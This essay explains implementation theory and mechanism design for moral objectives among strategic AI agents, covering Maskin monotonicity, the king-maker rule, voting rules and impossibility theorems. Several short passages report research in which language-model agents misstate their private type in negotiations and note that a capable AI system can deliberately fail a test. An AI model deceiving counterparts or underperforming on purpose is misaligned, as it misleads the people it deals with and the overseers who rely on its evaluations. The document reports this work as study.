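# Which moral objectives can incentives implement among strategic AI agents?

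## What it means to implement a moral objective

Implementation theory is a branch of economics about designers who know which result they would want in each set of circumstances, but don't know which circumstances hold. The people who do know have their own interests and may prefer a different result. So the designer sets the rules of a game for them to play, and the theory's results show when their play will produce the result the designer wants. The theory is part of mechanism design, a field that grew out of Leonid Hurwicz's work in the 1960s and early 1970s and earned Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson the 2007 Nobel prize in economics.

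Economists have mostly applied the theory to auctions, public goods and voting. The designer's goal can also be moral, such as making the worst-off member of a group as well off as possible, and the players can be software. Companies and individuals now use AI agents, programs built on language models, to bargain and trade for them. Anyone who sets the rules for how these agents interact faces the designer's problem.

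### Two consumers and an energy authority

In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) explained the problem using two consumers, Alice and Bob, and an energy authority that must choose one fuel for both. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety. Their rankings of the fuels also depend on how much weight they give to the future. They care mostly about the present in state 1 and a great deal about the future in state 2.

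| | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | The authority's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. A *state* is the set of facts that the designer does not observe, especially each agent's preferences. A *social choice rule* is the designer's objective, written as a list of the morally acceptable outcomes for each possible state. In this example each list has one outcome, but a list can have several.

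Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not. It could ask them, choosing oil if both say "state 1", gas if both say "state 2", and tossing a coin if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states. If Bob says "state 1", she raises the chance of gas from zero to one half by saying "state 2"; if Bob says "state 2", she raises it from one half to one. Saying "state 2" is therefore her *dominant strategy*, a strategy that is best for an agent whatever the others do. Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always says "state 1". The authority therefore always tosses a coin, and it chooses the right fuel half the time.

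Maskin's alternative drops the question altogether. Alice chooses a row and Bob, at the same moment, a column:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas, so Left is his dominant strategy. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power, so her best reply is Top, and the result is oil. In state 2, Alice prefers nuclear power to oil and gas to coal, so Bottom is her dominant strategy. Bob prefers gas to nuclear power, so his best reply is Right, and the result is gas. Each pair of moves is the only *Nash equilibrium* in its state. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own.

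A table of this kind is a *mechanism*, which specifies what each agent may do or say and which outcome follows from each combination of choices. This one works because it includes nuclear power, which the authority never wants. In state 1 Alice would like gas, but when Bob plays Left, her only other move brings nuclear power, which she ranks last. In state 2 Bob would like oil, but the prospect of nuclear power deters him in the same way.

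The example makes the strong assumption that Alice and Bob both know the state. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, note that formal justifications of Nash equilibrium usually require this assumption. When agents are unsure about one another, economists use a version of Nash equilibrium based on probabilities. Some rules have no table that works, because a rule must satisfy a condition now called Maskin monotonicity.

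### Why one good equilibrium is not enough

Maskin's table achieves *full implementation*, which means that in every state the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those the social choice rule accepts. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) split this into two requirements. Existence means that each accepted outcome results from some equilibrium. Uniqueness means that every equilibrium leads to an accepted outcome, though there may be many equilibria. *Partial implementation* is much less demanding, requiring only that at least one equilibrium lead to an accepted outcome, even if others do not.

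A truthful equilibrium can be worth little if the mechanism also has untruthful ones. Suppose three agents all know the state, and the designer asks each of them to report it and ignores a lone dissenter. If all three give the same report, none can change the outcome alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium whether the report is true or false. Maskin and Sjostrom observe that a mechanism like this has many untruthful equilibria beside the truthful one. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize, warns that the participants might end up playing one of the bad equilibria. Maskin gave the first general answer to this problem in 1977.

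The agents may even have a reason to choose the bad equilibrium. In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), an employer asks workers to report whether they are experts. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium, but so is every worker claiming to be an expert, and the workers prefer the latter. Redesigning the mechanism does not help if the employer requires only that the right outcome be an equilibrium whatever the workers know about one another. Any mechanism that meets this requirement also has an equilibrium that produces the workers' favourite outcome. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. *Market tallies* (2026) describes a trading scheme that checks whether the reports, taken together, match the known make-up of the market. Honest reports pass the check and trade follows. But some sets of false reports yield nothing, and no single trader can fix this by changing its own report.

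For a moral objective, uniqueness, which rules out unacceptable equilibria, arguably matters more than making every acceptable outcome an equilibrium. Little is lost if the group only ever reaches one of two acceptable outcomes. But if an unacceptable outcome is an equilibrium, the group can end up there even when each member acts sensibly.

### The objectives

What counts as acceptable depends on the moral theory. Write uᵢ(x) for the welfare of agent i in outcome x. An objective is *welfarist*, as Blackorby and Bossert define the term, if it ranks outcomes only by the agents' levels of well-being. Some objectives also need *interpersonal comparisons*, which are judgments that one agent gains or loses more than another, or is better off than another.

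| Objective | Outcome x is acceptable if | Welfarist | Interpersonal comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto efficiency | no outcome y has uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x) for every agent i | yes | none |
| Utilitarian sum | x maximises u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x) | yes | of gains and losses |
| Maximin | x maximises the smallest of u₁(x), …, uₙ(x) | yes | of levels |
| Leximin | x is best for the worst-off position, with ties going to the next-worst, and so on upwards | yes | of levels |
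| Equal welfare | u₁(x) = … = uₙ(x) | yes | of levels |
| No-envy | no agent prefers another's share to its own | no | none |
| Respect for rights | each agent has settled the matters in its own private sphere | no | none |

Weak Pareto efficiency excludes very little. In the energy example, it rules out only coal, which both consumers rank below oil in state 1 and below gas in state 2. The welfare sum and maximin are more selective and often disagree. Given welfare levels of (1, 3, 6) and (2, 3, 3) for three agents, a utilitarian chooses the first, with a total of ten against eight, and a follower of maximin chooses the second. Leximin breaks many of the ties that maximin leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* gives the distributions (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6), which are equally good by maximin but which leximin ranks in rising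 order. All of these numbers assume a common scale of welfare, but mechanisms respond to rankings, which causes problems for utilitarian and maximin rules.

No-envy is a form of equality that does not require a common scale for comparing agents' happiness. It holds when no agent, judging by its own preferences, would rather have another agent's share. Identical shares always pass this test, but they are usually wasteful, because agents with different tastes would gain by trading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no-envy is not welfarist, since a list of welfare levels does not show who would like to swap with whom.

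Rights are the hardest objective to fit into this framework. Suppose two people each have the right to choose the colour of their own shirt, and one wants to match while the other wants to differ. One of them will be disappointed. On an influential view that the encyclopedia credits to Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, both people's rights are respected whatever colours they wear, because each of them chose. A right of this sort concerns who decides, so whether it is respected depends on the mechanism as much as on the outcome. Full implementation, as defined above, depends only on outcomes. Maskin and Sjostrom say that their notion is consequentialist and that the structure of a mechanism does not matter.

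### Changing the rules and changing the rewards

The authority in Maskin's lecture worked only through the rules and left the consumers' preferences alone. A designer may also attach payments or penalties to what the agents do. Madmon and Tennenholtz give a small numerical example of each approach in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. The players are the people or firms who decide which AI agents to deploy.

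In the first example, two parties use agents to bargain over a contract. Before bargaining, each party picks either a strong, costly model or a cheap one. The second party may also add a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the bargaining more efficient but shifts power towards that party. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models and the second party adds the tool, and each receives a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, both still use cheap models, but the payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85, and the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47.

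Whether the ban helps depends on the objective, even in a game with two players and a few options. Madmon and Tennenholtz count it as an improvement, and by the utilitarian sum it is, because the resulting total of 8.47 is the highest in the game. By maximin the ban makes things slightly worse, because the lower payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85. Maximin would select the outcome where both parties use strong models and no tool, with payoffs of 3.91 and 4.23. The ban does not lead to that outcome, because each party still gains by switching to the cheap model.

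The second example uses payments. Two parties must pick a format for their agents' messages, either free language or a structured protocol. If both choose language, they get 5 and 3. If both choose structure, they get 3 and 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. Either match is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, both randomise and often fail to match, so their expected total is 11/6, compared with 8 when they match. The designer promises either party a bonus of 8 if it alone chooses language. A party that chooses language when the other chooses structure now gets 6, more than it would get by matching. Language becomes dominant for both parties, so the other two equilibria disappear. The designer never has to pay the bonus because both parties choose language.

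A ban is mathematically the limiting case of a penalty, one so large that nobody would incur it, but in practice the two require different powers. A platform can forbid a tool if it controls access to the tool, and it can pay or charge agents if it already prices what they use. In an open-source setting, there may be nobody who can do either.

The second lever can do more with AI agents than with people. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) model the designer as committing to a schedule of rewards for actions. The schedule can be finely graded, as when developers reinforce desired behaviour late in training, or all-or-nothing, as when a user decides what an agent may do on a computer. They add that such rewards need not cost money, so the designer can increase them at will. But a bonus offered to a finished agent changes what the agent gets from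 an action, while a reward during training can change what the agent later prefers. Training rewards are closer to what Savva and colleagues call the behavioural response to social dilemmas, which changes how agents play without changing the institution.

### What it means for an AI agent to prefer something

All of this presupposes that the players have preferences. Bergemann and colleagues distinguish two senses in which an AI system might have them. On the literal reading, training has given the system an objective, which it pursues. They concede that this objective is hard to identify, because a model first learns to predict text and further rounds of reward then modify it in complicated ways. On the other reading, a system has preferences if it chooses consistently enough to be described as if it were maximising some measure of utility, whatever goes on inside it. This second reading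 is close to a philosophical view called interpretationism, which *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes from Goldstein and Lederman. On that view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

Implementation theory can treat preferences as shorthand for choices, but those choices must be coherent, and whether they are is a question for experiment. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then carry out, or at least begin, the one they chose. The choices were stable enough to rank the tasks, and more capable models had fewer cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A). Several models also favoured an option because of its position on the page, a bias the researchers had to correct for. The researchers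 also cite parallel work that found only moderate coherence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can be coherent about the economic content of a choice and still react to features that should be irrelevant. This is a problem for a designer, because relabelling the moves in a mechanism could change how the agents play it.

The two readings can also differ. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to avoid tedious work, although training often rewards them for doing it. A designer who assumed that agents want whatever their training rewarded would have been wrong about these models.

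An agent can have preferences without being strategic, but deployed agents have reasons to be strategic because they act for owners with competing interests and often know things the other side does not. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulates a supply chain in which buyers privately know whether they are a high type, with larger orders, or a low type. High-type buyers pose as low types at an average rate of 13.8 per cent, while low-type buyers misrepresent their type at a rate of 1.3 per cent. Theory predicts this pattern because a seller who recognises a high type can extract more from it. Agents may also conceal what they can do. Bergemann and colleagues build their model around the fact that a capable system can fail a test on purpose, while a weak one cannot fake a pass.

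Current agents do not play as flawlessly as textbook game theory assumes. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested language models in bargaining with private information and found that the better-informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more than the uninformed ones, so their information did not get them a better price.

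## Efficiency without a dictator: the king-maker committee

Three agents must choose one of three options, a, b or c. The designer wants an efficient choice but does not want the same agent to decide every time. A social choice rule is *dictatorial* if in every state it accepts only the favourite of one fixed agent. Dictatorship is efficient, since no option can be better for everyone than the dictator's favourite, and it is trivial to implement, because the designer can let the dictator choose. It is harder to get efficient results from self-interested agents while sharing power among them.

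The king-maker rule manages it. The rule comes from Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, the published version of his 1977 paper, and Savva and colleagues illustrate it with these rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | c | b |
| Agent 2 | a | b | c |
| Agent 3 | b | c | a |

The rule accepts only the favourites of agents 2 and 3, here a and b. To implement it, the designer has agent 1 name one of the other two as king, and the king chooses the option. All three can move at the same time. Agent 1 writes down "2" or "3", agents 2 and 3 each write down an option, and the designer adopts the option written by the agent whom agent 1 named.

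Every Nash equilibrium of this game leads to a or b. If agent 1 names agent 2, the outcome is whatever agent 2 writes down, so agent 2 would gain by changing its answer unless it has written a. If agent 1 names agent 3, then agent 3 must have written b for the same reason.

Both options also occur in equilibrium. Option a results when agent 1 names agent 2, and agents 2 and 3 both write a. Agent 2 gets its favourite, agent 3's answer has no effect, and agent 1 would get a from either king. Option b results when agent 1 names agent 3, and agents 2 and 3 both write b. Agent 1 ranks b last but would get it from either king. The equilibrium outcomes are therefore exactly the favourites of agents 2 and 3. The same argument works for any rankings, so the game fully implements the rule.

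The equilibrium that leads to b is fragile, however. Agent 2 writes b despite preferring a, and this does agent 2 no harm only because agent 1 has named somebody else. Writing a would never be worse for agent 2, and would be better if agent 1 named agent 2. If agents avoid strategies of this kind, agents 2 and 3 always write their true favourites and agent 1 picks whichever it prefers, so the result is always a. The designer still never gets an unacceptable outcome, but b, which is also acceptable, no longer occurs.

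The rule is efficient because it accepts only options that some agent ranks first. It also has no dictator, because agent 1 must accept b if both others rank it first, and neither agent 2 nor agent 3 can be sure of becoming king. But it is a weak moral objective because it can reject a good compromise. Suppose agent 1 ranks the options c, a, b, agent 2 ranks them a, c, b, and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. Option c is one agent's favourite and everyone else's second choice, yet the rule accepts only a and b, each of which some agent ranks last. A designer who cares about compromise would want a different rule, and would need to know whether any game could implement it.

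### The test a rule must pass

Maskin monotonicity is the test. Write Lᵢ(x, θ) for agent i's *lower contour set* at outcome x in state θ, which contains every outcome that i likes no better than x in that state, including x itself. In the first table, agent 3's lower contour set at c is {a, c}, and at b it is {a, b, c}. When the state changes, x falls in i's ranking if some outcome drops out of this set. A rule F is *Maskin monotonic* if the following holds for every outcome x and every pair of states θ and θ′:

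If x ∈ F(θ), and Lᵢ(x, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(x, θ′) for every agent i, then x ∈ F(θ′).

An accepted outcome stays accepted unless it drops below some alternative in someone's ranking. The king-maker rule meets this condition because a king's favourite outcome remains the favourite unless it drops below an alternative in that king's ranking.

Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof that every implementable rule must be monotonic. Suppose a mechanism implements F, and F accepts x in state θ. Then some combination of messages is an equilibrium in θ and leads to x. Any outcome that agent i could bring about by changing only its own message is no better for i than x, so it lies in Lᵢ(x, θ). If x falls in nobody's ranking between θ and θ′, that outcome also lies in Lᵢ(x, θ′). So no agent gains by deviating in θ′, and the same messages are an equilibrium there and still lead to x. Full implementation then requires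 F to accept x in θ′.

A small change to the energy example produces a rule that no mechanism can implement. In Maskin's modified version, Bob's ranking is nuclear, oil, coal, gas in both states. Alice always ranks gas first and oil second, but she ranks coal above nuclear power in state 1 and below it in state 2. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. But oil doesn't fall in either person's ranking from state 1 to state 2, so any equilibrium that leads to oil in state 1 is also an equilibrium in state 2.

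*Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) states the condition the other way round, for rules that accept one outcome per state. If the right outcome changes from one state to another, there must be a "whistle-blower", an agent whose ranking of the old outcome against some alternative reverses. The paper calls that alternative a test allocation. In the original energy example, Alice is the whistle-blower when the true state is 2 and the pair are playing the moves that bring oil. Nuclear power is the test allocation, because she prefers it to oil in state 2 but not in state 1.

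### Maskin's general mechanism

Monotonicity is nearly enough to make a rule implementable. Maskin proved that with three or more agents, any monotonic rule is implementable if it also satisfies *no veto power*, which requires the rule to accept any outcome that all agents but one rank first. The king-maker rule also satisfies no veto power, because any two of its three agents include agent 2 or agent 3.

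The proof constructs one mechanism that works for every such rule. Each agent announces a state, an outcome and a whole number from 1 to n, where n is the number of agents. The designer then proceeds as follows:

- **Consensus.** If all agents announce the same state and the same outcome, and the rule accepts that outcome in that state, the designer adopts it.
- **Lone dissent.** If all agents but one announce such a pair, the designer looks up the dissenter's ranking in the state that the others announced. The dissenter gets the outcome it asks for if, according to that ranking, it is no better for the dissenter than the agreed one. Otherwise the agreed outcome stands.
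- **Numbers game.** In every other case, the designer adds up the numbers and divides by n. The remainder picks out one agent (a remainder of zero picks agent n), and that agent gets the outcome it announced.

Truthful agreement on an accepted outcome is an equilibrium. A lone dissenter can only obtain outcomes that are truly no better for it, so it has no reason to dissent.

The agents may also agree on a false state. Suppose the true rankings are those in the first table, but all three agents pretend that agent 3 ranks c first, b second and a last, and all propose c. The king-maker rule accepts c in the pretended state but not in the true one. If agent 3 dissents and asks for b, the designer grants the request because b is worse for agent 3 than c under the pretended ranking. Agent 3 actually prefers b to c, so it gains by dissenting, and the false agreement is not an equilibrium.

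Monotonicity guarantees such a dissenter whenever agreement on a false state would lead to an outcome the rule rejects in the true state. Suppose everyone announces the false state θ and an outcome x that the rule accepts in θ, and nobody gains by dissenting. By dissenting, each agent could have obtained any outcome it ranks no higher than x in θ, so it must not prefer any of those outcomes to x in the true state. No outcome has therefore overtaken x in any agent's ranking, and by monotonicity the rule also accepts x in the true state, so the designer gets an acceptable outcome even though the agents lied about the state.

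That leaves combinations of messages without full agreement. In the numbers game, any agent can make itself the winner, given what the others have announced. Suppose three agents announce 1, 2 and 2. The sum is 5, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so agent 2 wins. Agent 3 could win by switching to 3, which makes the sum 6, and agent 1 could win by switching to 3, which makes it 7. When there is a lone dissenter, each of the other agents can break away from the majority to start a numbers game and win it. So in an equilibrium without consensus, at least n − 1 agents must already have their favourite outcome, or one of them would switch. No veto power then implies that this outcome is one the rule allows.

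The lone-dissent rule needs three agents because, as Maskin points out in his lecture, a designer who sees two agents disagree cannot tell which of them has deviated. With three, the designer can see which one disagrees with the other two.

### The objection to the numbers game

The proof above covers only equilibria in which agents do not randomise their messages. Maskin and Sjostrom warn that if agents do randomise, the mechanism can have equilibria with unacceptable outcomes. Consider again the committee in which c is the compromise. Suppose each agent announces its favourite, together with a state in which that favourite is unacceptable under the king-maker rule, and picks its number at random. No agent can produce an acceptable agreement by changing only its own message, so the numbers game always determines the outcome. Each agent wins a third of the time whatever number it picks, and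 each has already asked for its favourite, so none can do better. This is therefore an equilibrium, and a third of the time its outcome is c, which is unacceptable under the rule.

Maskin repaired this by letting each agent announce any positive whole number, with the highest number winning. Agents may also make their requests conditional on what the others turn out to have agreed. The repair works, but the contest has no best move, because someone can always name a higher number. Bad equilibria disappear only because agents who disagree always want to name a higher number than the others. Real agents would stop somewhere, but the theory doesn't predict what they would do in that position. For the same reason, some theorists want to exclude mechanisms that contain endless chains of strategies, each dominated by the next.

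Mezzetti and Renou (2010), in *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, require the outcomes of all equilibria, including those in which agents randomise, to match the outcomes the rule accepts. They do not require each accepted outcome to have an equilibrium without randomisation. This replaces Maskin monotonicity with a weaker condition, so some rules that are not Maskin monotonic become implementable.

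Few people would propose running the general mechanism. Maskin and Sjostrom say that such mechanisms are not meant to be realistic and that applications call for much simpler ones. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez 2023) treats Nash implementation as an example of research done for understanding rather than use, and the general mechanism as a construction made for the proof. The objection therefore applies more to the theorem's breadth than to particular cases such as the king-maker game and Maskin's table for the energy authority, neither of which uses numbers.

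### Where no veto power fails

The no-veto-power condition is sufficient for implementation when combined with monotonicity, but it is not necessary. It holds automatically when the agents are dividing goods and each wants more for itself, because no two of them can have the same favourite division. It can fail in a committee. In an example from Maskin and Sjostrom, three agents use a rule that accepts a if a majority prefers a to b, accepts b if a majority prefers b to a, and accepts c only if everyone ranks c first. If two agents rank c first and the third does not, the rule rejects c, so the third agent has a veto.

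Maskin's mechanism fails here. Suppose agents 2 and 3 truly rank c first, while agent 1 ranks b first, c second and a last. Agents 2 and 3 announce outcome a and a false state in which agent 1 ranks b first, a second and c last. Agent 1 dissents and asks for c, and the designer grants it because c is worse than a for agent 1 in the announced state. Agents 2 and 3 now have their favourite outcome, and agent 1 prefers c to a, the only other outcome it can get. No agent gains by changing its announcement, so the mechanism produces the rejected outcome c.

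The designer can fix this by ignoring dissent in favour of c, which Maskin and Sjostrom call an "awkward outcome" for agent 1 in this situation. The rule becomes implementable once dissenters cannot obtain such outcomes. But removing these outcomes makes false agreement harder to break, so the rule must satisfy a stronger form of monotonicity, in which the lower contour sets exclude them. This stronger condition is necessary and sufficient when there are at least three agents and they may have any strict ranking. *Nash Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1990) gives the exact condition for all settings with three or more agents, and another for two agents, where no general sufficient condition had been known.

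### Borda scoring fails the test

Many familiar voting rules fail monotonicity. Under Borda scoring with three options, an agent's first choice gets two points, its second choice one and its last choice none, and the option with the most points wins. Take five agents:

| | Three agents | Two agents | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | a, b, c | b, c, a | 6 | 7 | 2 |
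| State 2 | a, b, c | b, a, c | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Option b wins in state 1 and a wins in state 2, even though b has not fallen in any agent's ranking. Three agents still place b between a and c, and the other two still rank it first. The only change is that those two moved a above c, which gave a two more points. Monotonicity would require b to remain a winner, so no mechanism implements Borda scoring in Nash equilibrium.

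We can also see this problem in the agents' incentives. Suppose state 2 is the true state and the designer asks for rankings and adds up the points. If the two agents who favour b both falsely put a last, b wins by 7 to 6. If only one of them does so, a and b tie on 7. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, Borda knew that insincere voters could exploit the scheme and intended it only for "honest men". The failure of monotonicity is a deeper problem because it rules out every other game the designer might try, including games in which nobody reports a ranking.

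Borda scoring also violates no veto power when there are more options than agents. Suppose two of three agents rank four options b, a, c, d and the third ranks them a, c, d, b. With three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last, a beats b by 7 to 6, although all but one agent rank b first.

Plurality voting, which counts only first places, is no better. Suppose three agents rank a first, two rank b first, and two rank the options c, b, a. Option a wins with three votes. If the last two agents change their rankings to b, c, a, then b wins with four votes, even though those two agents ranked a last both before and after the change. Maskin and Sjostrom add that with three or more options, neither plurality voting nor Borda scoring has even a weak implementation. In a weak implementation, every equilibrium outcome is acceptable, but some acceptable outcomes may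 never occur.

### When only a dictatorship will do

Three theorems limit what a designer can do in a committee. Each assumes that the agents may have any strict ranking of the options and concludes that the rule must be dictatorial.

| Theorem | Number of agents | The rule | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | any | accepts one outcome per state, with at least three outcomes possible | honesty is a dominant strategy |
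| Muller–Satterthwaite | any | accepts one outcome per state, with at least three outcomes possible | Nash equilibrium |
| Hurwicz–Schmeidler | two | weakly Pareto efficient, with one or several outcomes per state | Nash equilibrium |

In the first two theorems, the dictator gets its favourite among the outcomes the rule ever accepts, which may not include every conceivable option.

For rules with one outcome per state, Nash equilibrium is not much more permissive than dominant strategies, even though each agent needs a best reply only to what the others actually do. Suppose such a rule is monotonic, and an agent would get a by reporting its true ranking and b, which it prefers, by lying. Now suppose the agent's ranking had b first and a second, with everyone else's unchanged. Compared with the lie, b has not fallen, so the rule must select b. Compared with the truth, a has not fallen either,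 because only b is now above it and b was already above it. The rule must therefore select a as well, which contradicts its having only one outcome. So an agent never gains by lying under a monotonic rule of this kind, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the rule is dictatorial. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, similarly notes that on some domains of preferences, moving from dominant strategies to Nash equilibrium adds no new single-valued rules.

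The contradiction does not arise if a rule may accept both a and b. The king-maker rule avoids it this way, as does the rule that accepts every weakly Pareto efficient outcome, which is monotonic and satisfies no veto power in every setting. The designer must then be satisfied with any of the accepted outcomes. Suppose the designer narrows the king-maker rule by accepting only whichever of the two favourites agent 1 prefers. If agent 1 ranks the options c, a, b, agent 2 ranks a first and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a, the narrowed rule accepts a. If agent 3 changes to c, b, a, it accepts c instead, although a has fallen in nobody's ranking. The narrowed rule therefore fails monotonicity and has no Nash implementation, though a staged game in which agent 1 visibly moves first would implement it.

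Set-valued rules also have limits when agents can be indifferent between options. Full Pareto efficiency is stricter than the weak form because it also rules out an outcome when another is better for some agents and worse for none. Maskin and Sjostrom show that no monotonic rule can guarantee it when every ranking is possible, including those with ties. Suppose the rule accepts a in a state where one agent prefers b, and every other agent then becomes indifferent between the two. Option a has not dropped below any option in anyone's ranking, so the rule must still accept it, even though b is now better for one agent and worse for none. The king-maker game has the same weakness, because a king who is indifferent between two favourites may choose the one that the other agents like less.

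Restricting the possible preferences can also avoid a dictator. With only two options and an odd number of agents, majority rule accepts one outcome per state, satisfies monotonicity and gives nobody a reason to lie. The same is possible with more options if they lie along a line and each agent has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The designer can then choose the middle ideal point. If three agents want budgets of 2, 5 and 9, the result is 5. The agent who wants 9 changes nothing by asking for 20, and asking for less than 5 would only move the result further from 9.

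### Two agents

Accepting several outcomes does not help when there are only two agents. *Construction of Outcome Functions Guaranteeing Existence and Pareto Optimality of Nash Equilibria* (Schmeidler and Hurwicz, 1978) shows that, with more than two people, a game without a dictator can have an equilibrium for every set of rankings and only efficient equilibria, provided that indifference is excluded or only weak efficiency is required. With two people, every such game has a dictator. In a two-member king-maker committee, for example, agent 1 can name only agent 2, who is therefore a dictator.

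Maskin and Sjostrom's proof starts by supposing that neither agent can secure some option a, meaning that neither can get it whatever message the other sends. Then each agent has a message that prevents the other from getting a. If they send those two messages, the result is some other option x, and neither can reach a by changing its message alone. When both agents rank a first and x second, these messages are an equilibrium, although both agents would prefer a. An efficient mechanism must therefore let at least one agent secure each option. But if agent 1 could secure a and agent 2 could secure a different option b, the game would have no equilibrium when agent 1 ranks a first and agent 2 ranks b first. So the same agent must be able to secure every option, which makes that agent a dictator.

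Related obstacles arise in bargaining between two parties. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) finds that a rule for choosing a compromise between two agents violates Maskin monotonicity. The paper also cites Hannu Vartiainen's result that no bargaining solution that is Pareto efficient and treats the parties symmetrically can be implemented in Nash equilibrium.

The theorem does not apply to Alice and Bob because the authority knows that only two states are possible. It requires every combination of strict rankings to be possible, including those in which both consumers rank the same fuel first, and the energy example excludes most combinations. The theorem also does not cover two agents dividing goods, because the designer knows that each wants more. In a mechanism that Maskin and Sjostrom describe, each agent announces a division and both agents' preferences. If the announcements match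 and the rule accepts the division, the designer carries it out. If the agents disagree about only one agent's preferences, that agent receives the share it asks for, provided that the other's announcement implies that this share is no better for it than the one the other proposed. In every other case of disagreement, both agents receive nothing. This mechanism implements any monotonic rule that always gives each agent something, and it needs no third agent to identify the deviator. However, it requires an outcome that both agents are sure to dislike. Receiving nothing is such an outcome when agents divide goods, but none exists for a committee whose members might rank the options in any order.

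## Sums and worst-off positions: a division that rankings cannot settle

The two-agent mechanism for dividing goods works only for monotonic rules, and neither the utilitarian sum nor maximin is monotonic. Both rules depend on interpersonal comparisons, which the agents' choices in a game do not reveal.

Suppose A and B can end up with division x or division y. A third outcome, z, leaves both with nothing and gives each a utility of 0. The designer thinks three states are possible, which differ only in the size of B's utilities:

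| | Utilities of A and B in x | Utilities of A and B in y | Larger sum | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 5 and 3 | 2 and 5 | x, by 8 to 7 | x, by 3 to 2 |
| State 2 (B's utilities doubled) | 5 and 6 | 2 and 10 | y, by 12 to 11 | x, by 5 to 2 |
| State 3 (B's utilities divided by three) | 5 and 1 | 2 and 1⅔ | x, by 6 to 3⅔ | y, by 1⅔ to 1 |

In every state, A ranks the outcomes x, y, z and B ranks them y, x, z. Each agent's attitude to risk is also the same in every state. In state 1, B is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of y and z otherwise, because both are worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to B. B is also indifferent in state 2, where both are worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and in state 3, where both are worth 0.6 × 1⅔ = 1.

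A mechanism's equilibria depend only on the agents' preferences, which are the same in all three states, so its equilibria are the same in all three as well. The designer could ask B how much is at stake, but if the answer "a great deal" leads to y, B has the same reason to give that answer in every state. A utilitarian designer wants y only in state 2 and a maximin designer wants y only in state 3, so no mechanism can satisfy either of them.

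### Only ordinal rules can be implemented

Maskin and Sjostrom call a rule *ordinal* if it accepts the same outcomes in any two states where the agents have the same preferences. An ordinal rule may respond to any change in an agent's preferences, including those over lotteries, but not to how strong one agent's preference is compared with another's. Every monotonic rule is ordinal, because an outcome cannot fall in anyone's ranking if no ranking changes. Some ordinal rules, such as Borda scoring, are not monotonic.

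This difference matters when economists refine Nash equilibrium by discarding equilibria they consider implausible. One refinement discards any equilibrium in which an agent uses a weakly dominated strategy, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If there are at least three agents and none is ever indifferent among all the options, any ordinal rule that satisfies the no-veto-power condition can be implemented in the remaining equilibria. The five-agent Borda example meets these conditions, so this refinement makes it implementable.

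No refinement makes the sum or maximin implementable. Whether a strategy is dominated depends on the agents' preferences, as does whether a group would gain by deviating together. Preferences also determine what can be achieved with games played in stages and with approximate implementation, which tolerates a small chance of a wrong outcome. If the preferences are the same in two states, each of these methods produces the same results in both. The designer has to settle for a rule that treats the three states alike, such as weak Pareto efficiency, which accepts both x and y in all of them.

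### Arrow's theorem and the missing comparisons

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns a related problem, which is how to combine individual rankings into a ranking for the group. Arrow showed that with three or more options, no method that works for all individual rankings can meet three conditions together:

- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
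- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- **No dictator.** No individual's preferences always decide the group's.

The economist Amartya Sen showed that allowing comparisons between people makes more methods available. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, set out which objective follows from which kind of comparison. They assume unanimity and continuity (small changes in welfare do not abruptly reverse a ranking). They also assume independence, except where the table mentions a benchmark.

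| What the designer can compare | Changes to the utilities that must not matter | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's gains with its own other gains | Multiplying each agent's utilities by its own positive factor and adding its own constant | Dictatorship |
| The same, with a fixed benchmark outcome | The same | The product of the agents' gains over the benchmark |
| One agent's gains with another's | A common factor, with a separate constant for each agent | A weighted sum |
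| Who is worse off than whom | Any increasing transformation applied to everyone alike | Maximin, if the rule treats agents alike and favours transfers to the worse-off |
| Both gains and levels | A common factor and a common constant | Average welfare, adjusted for inequality |

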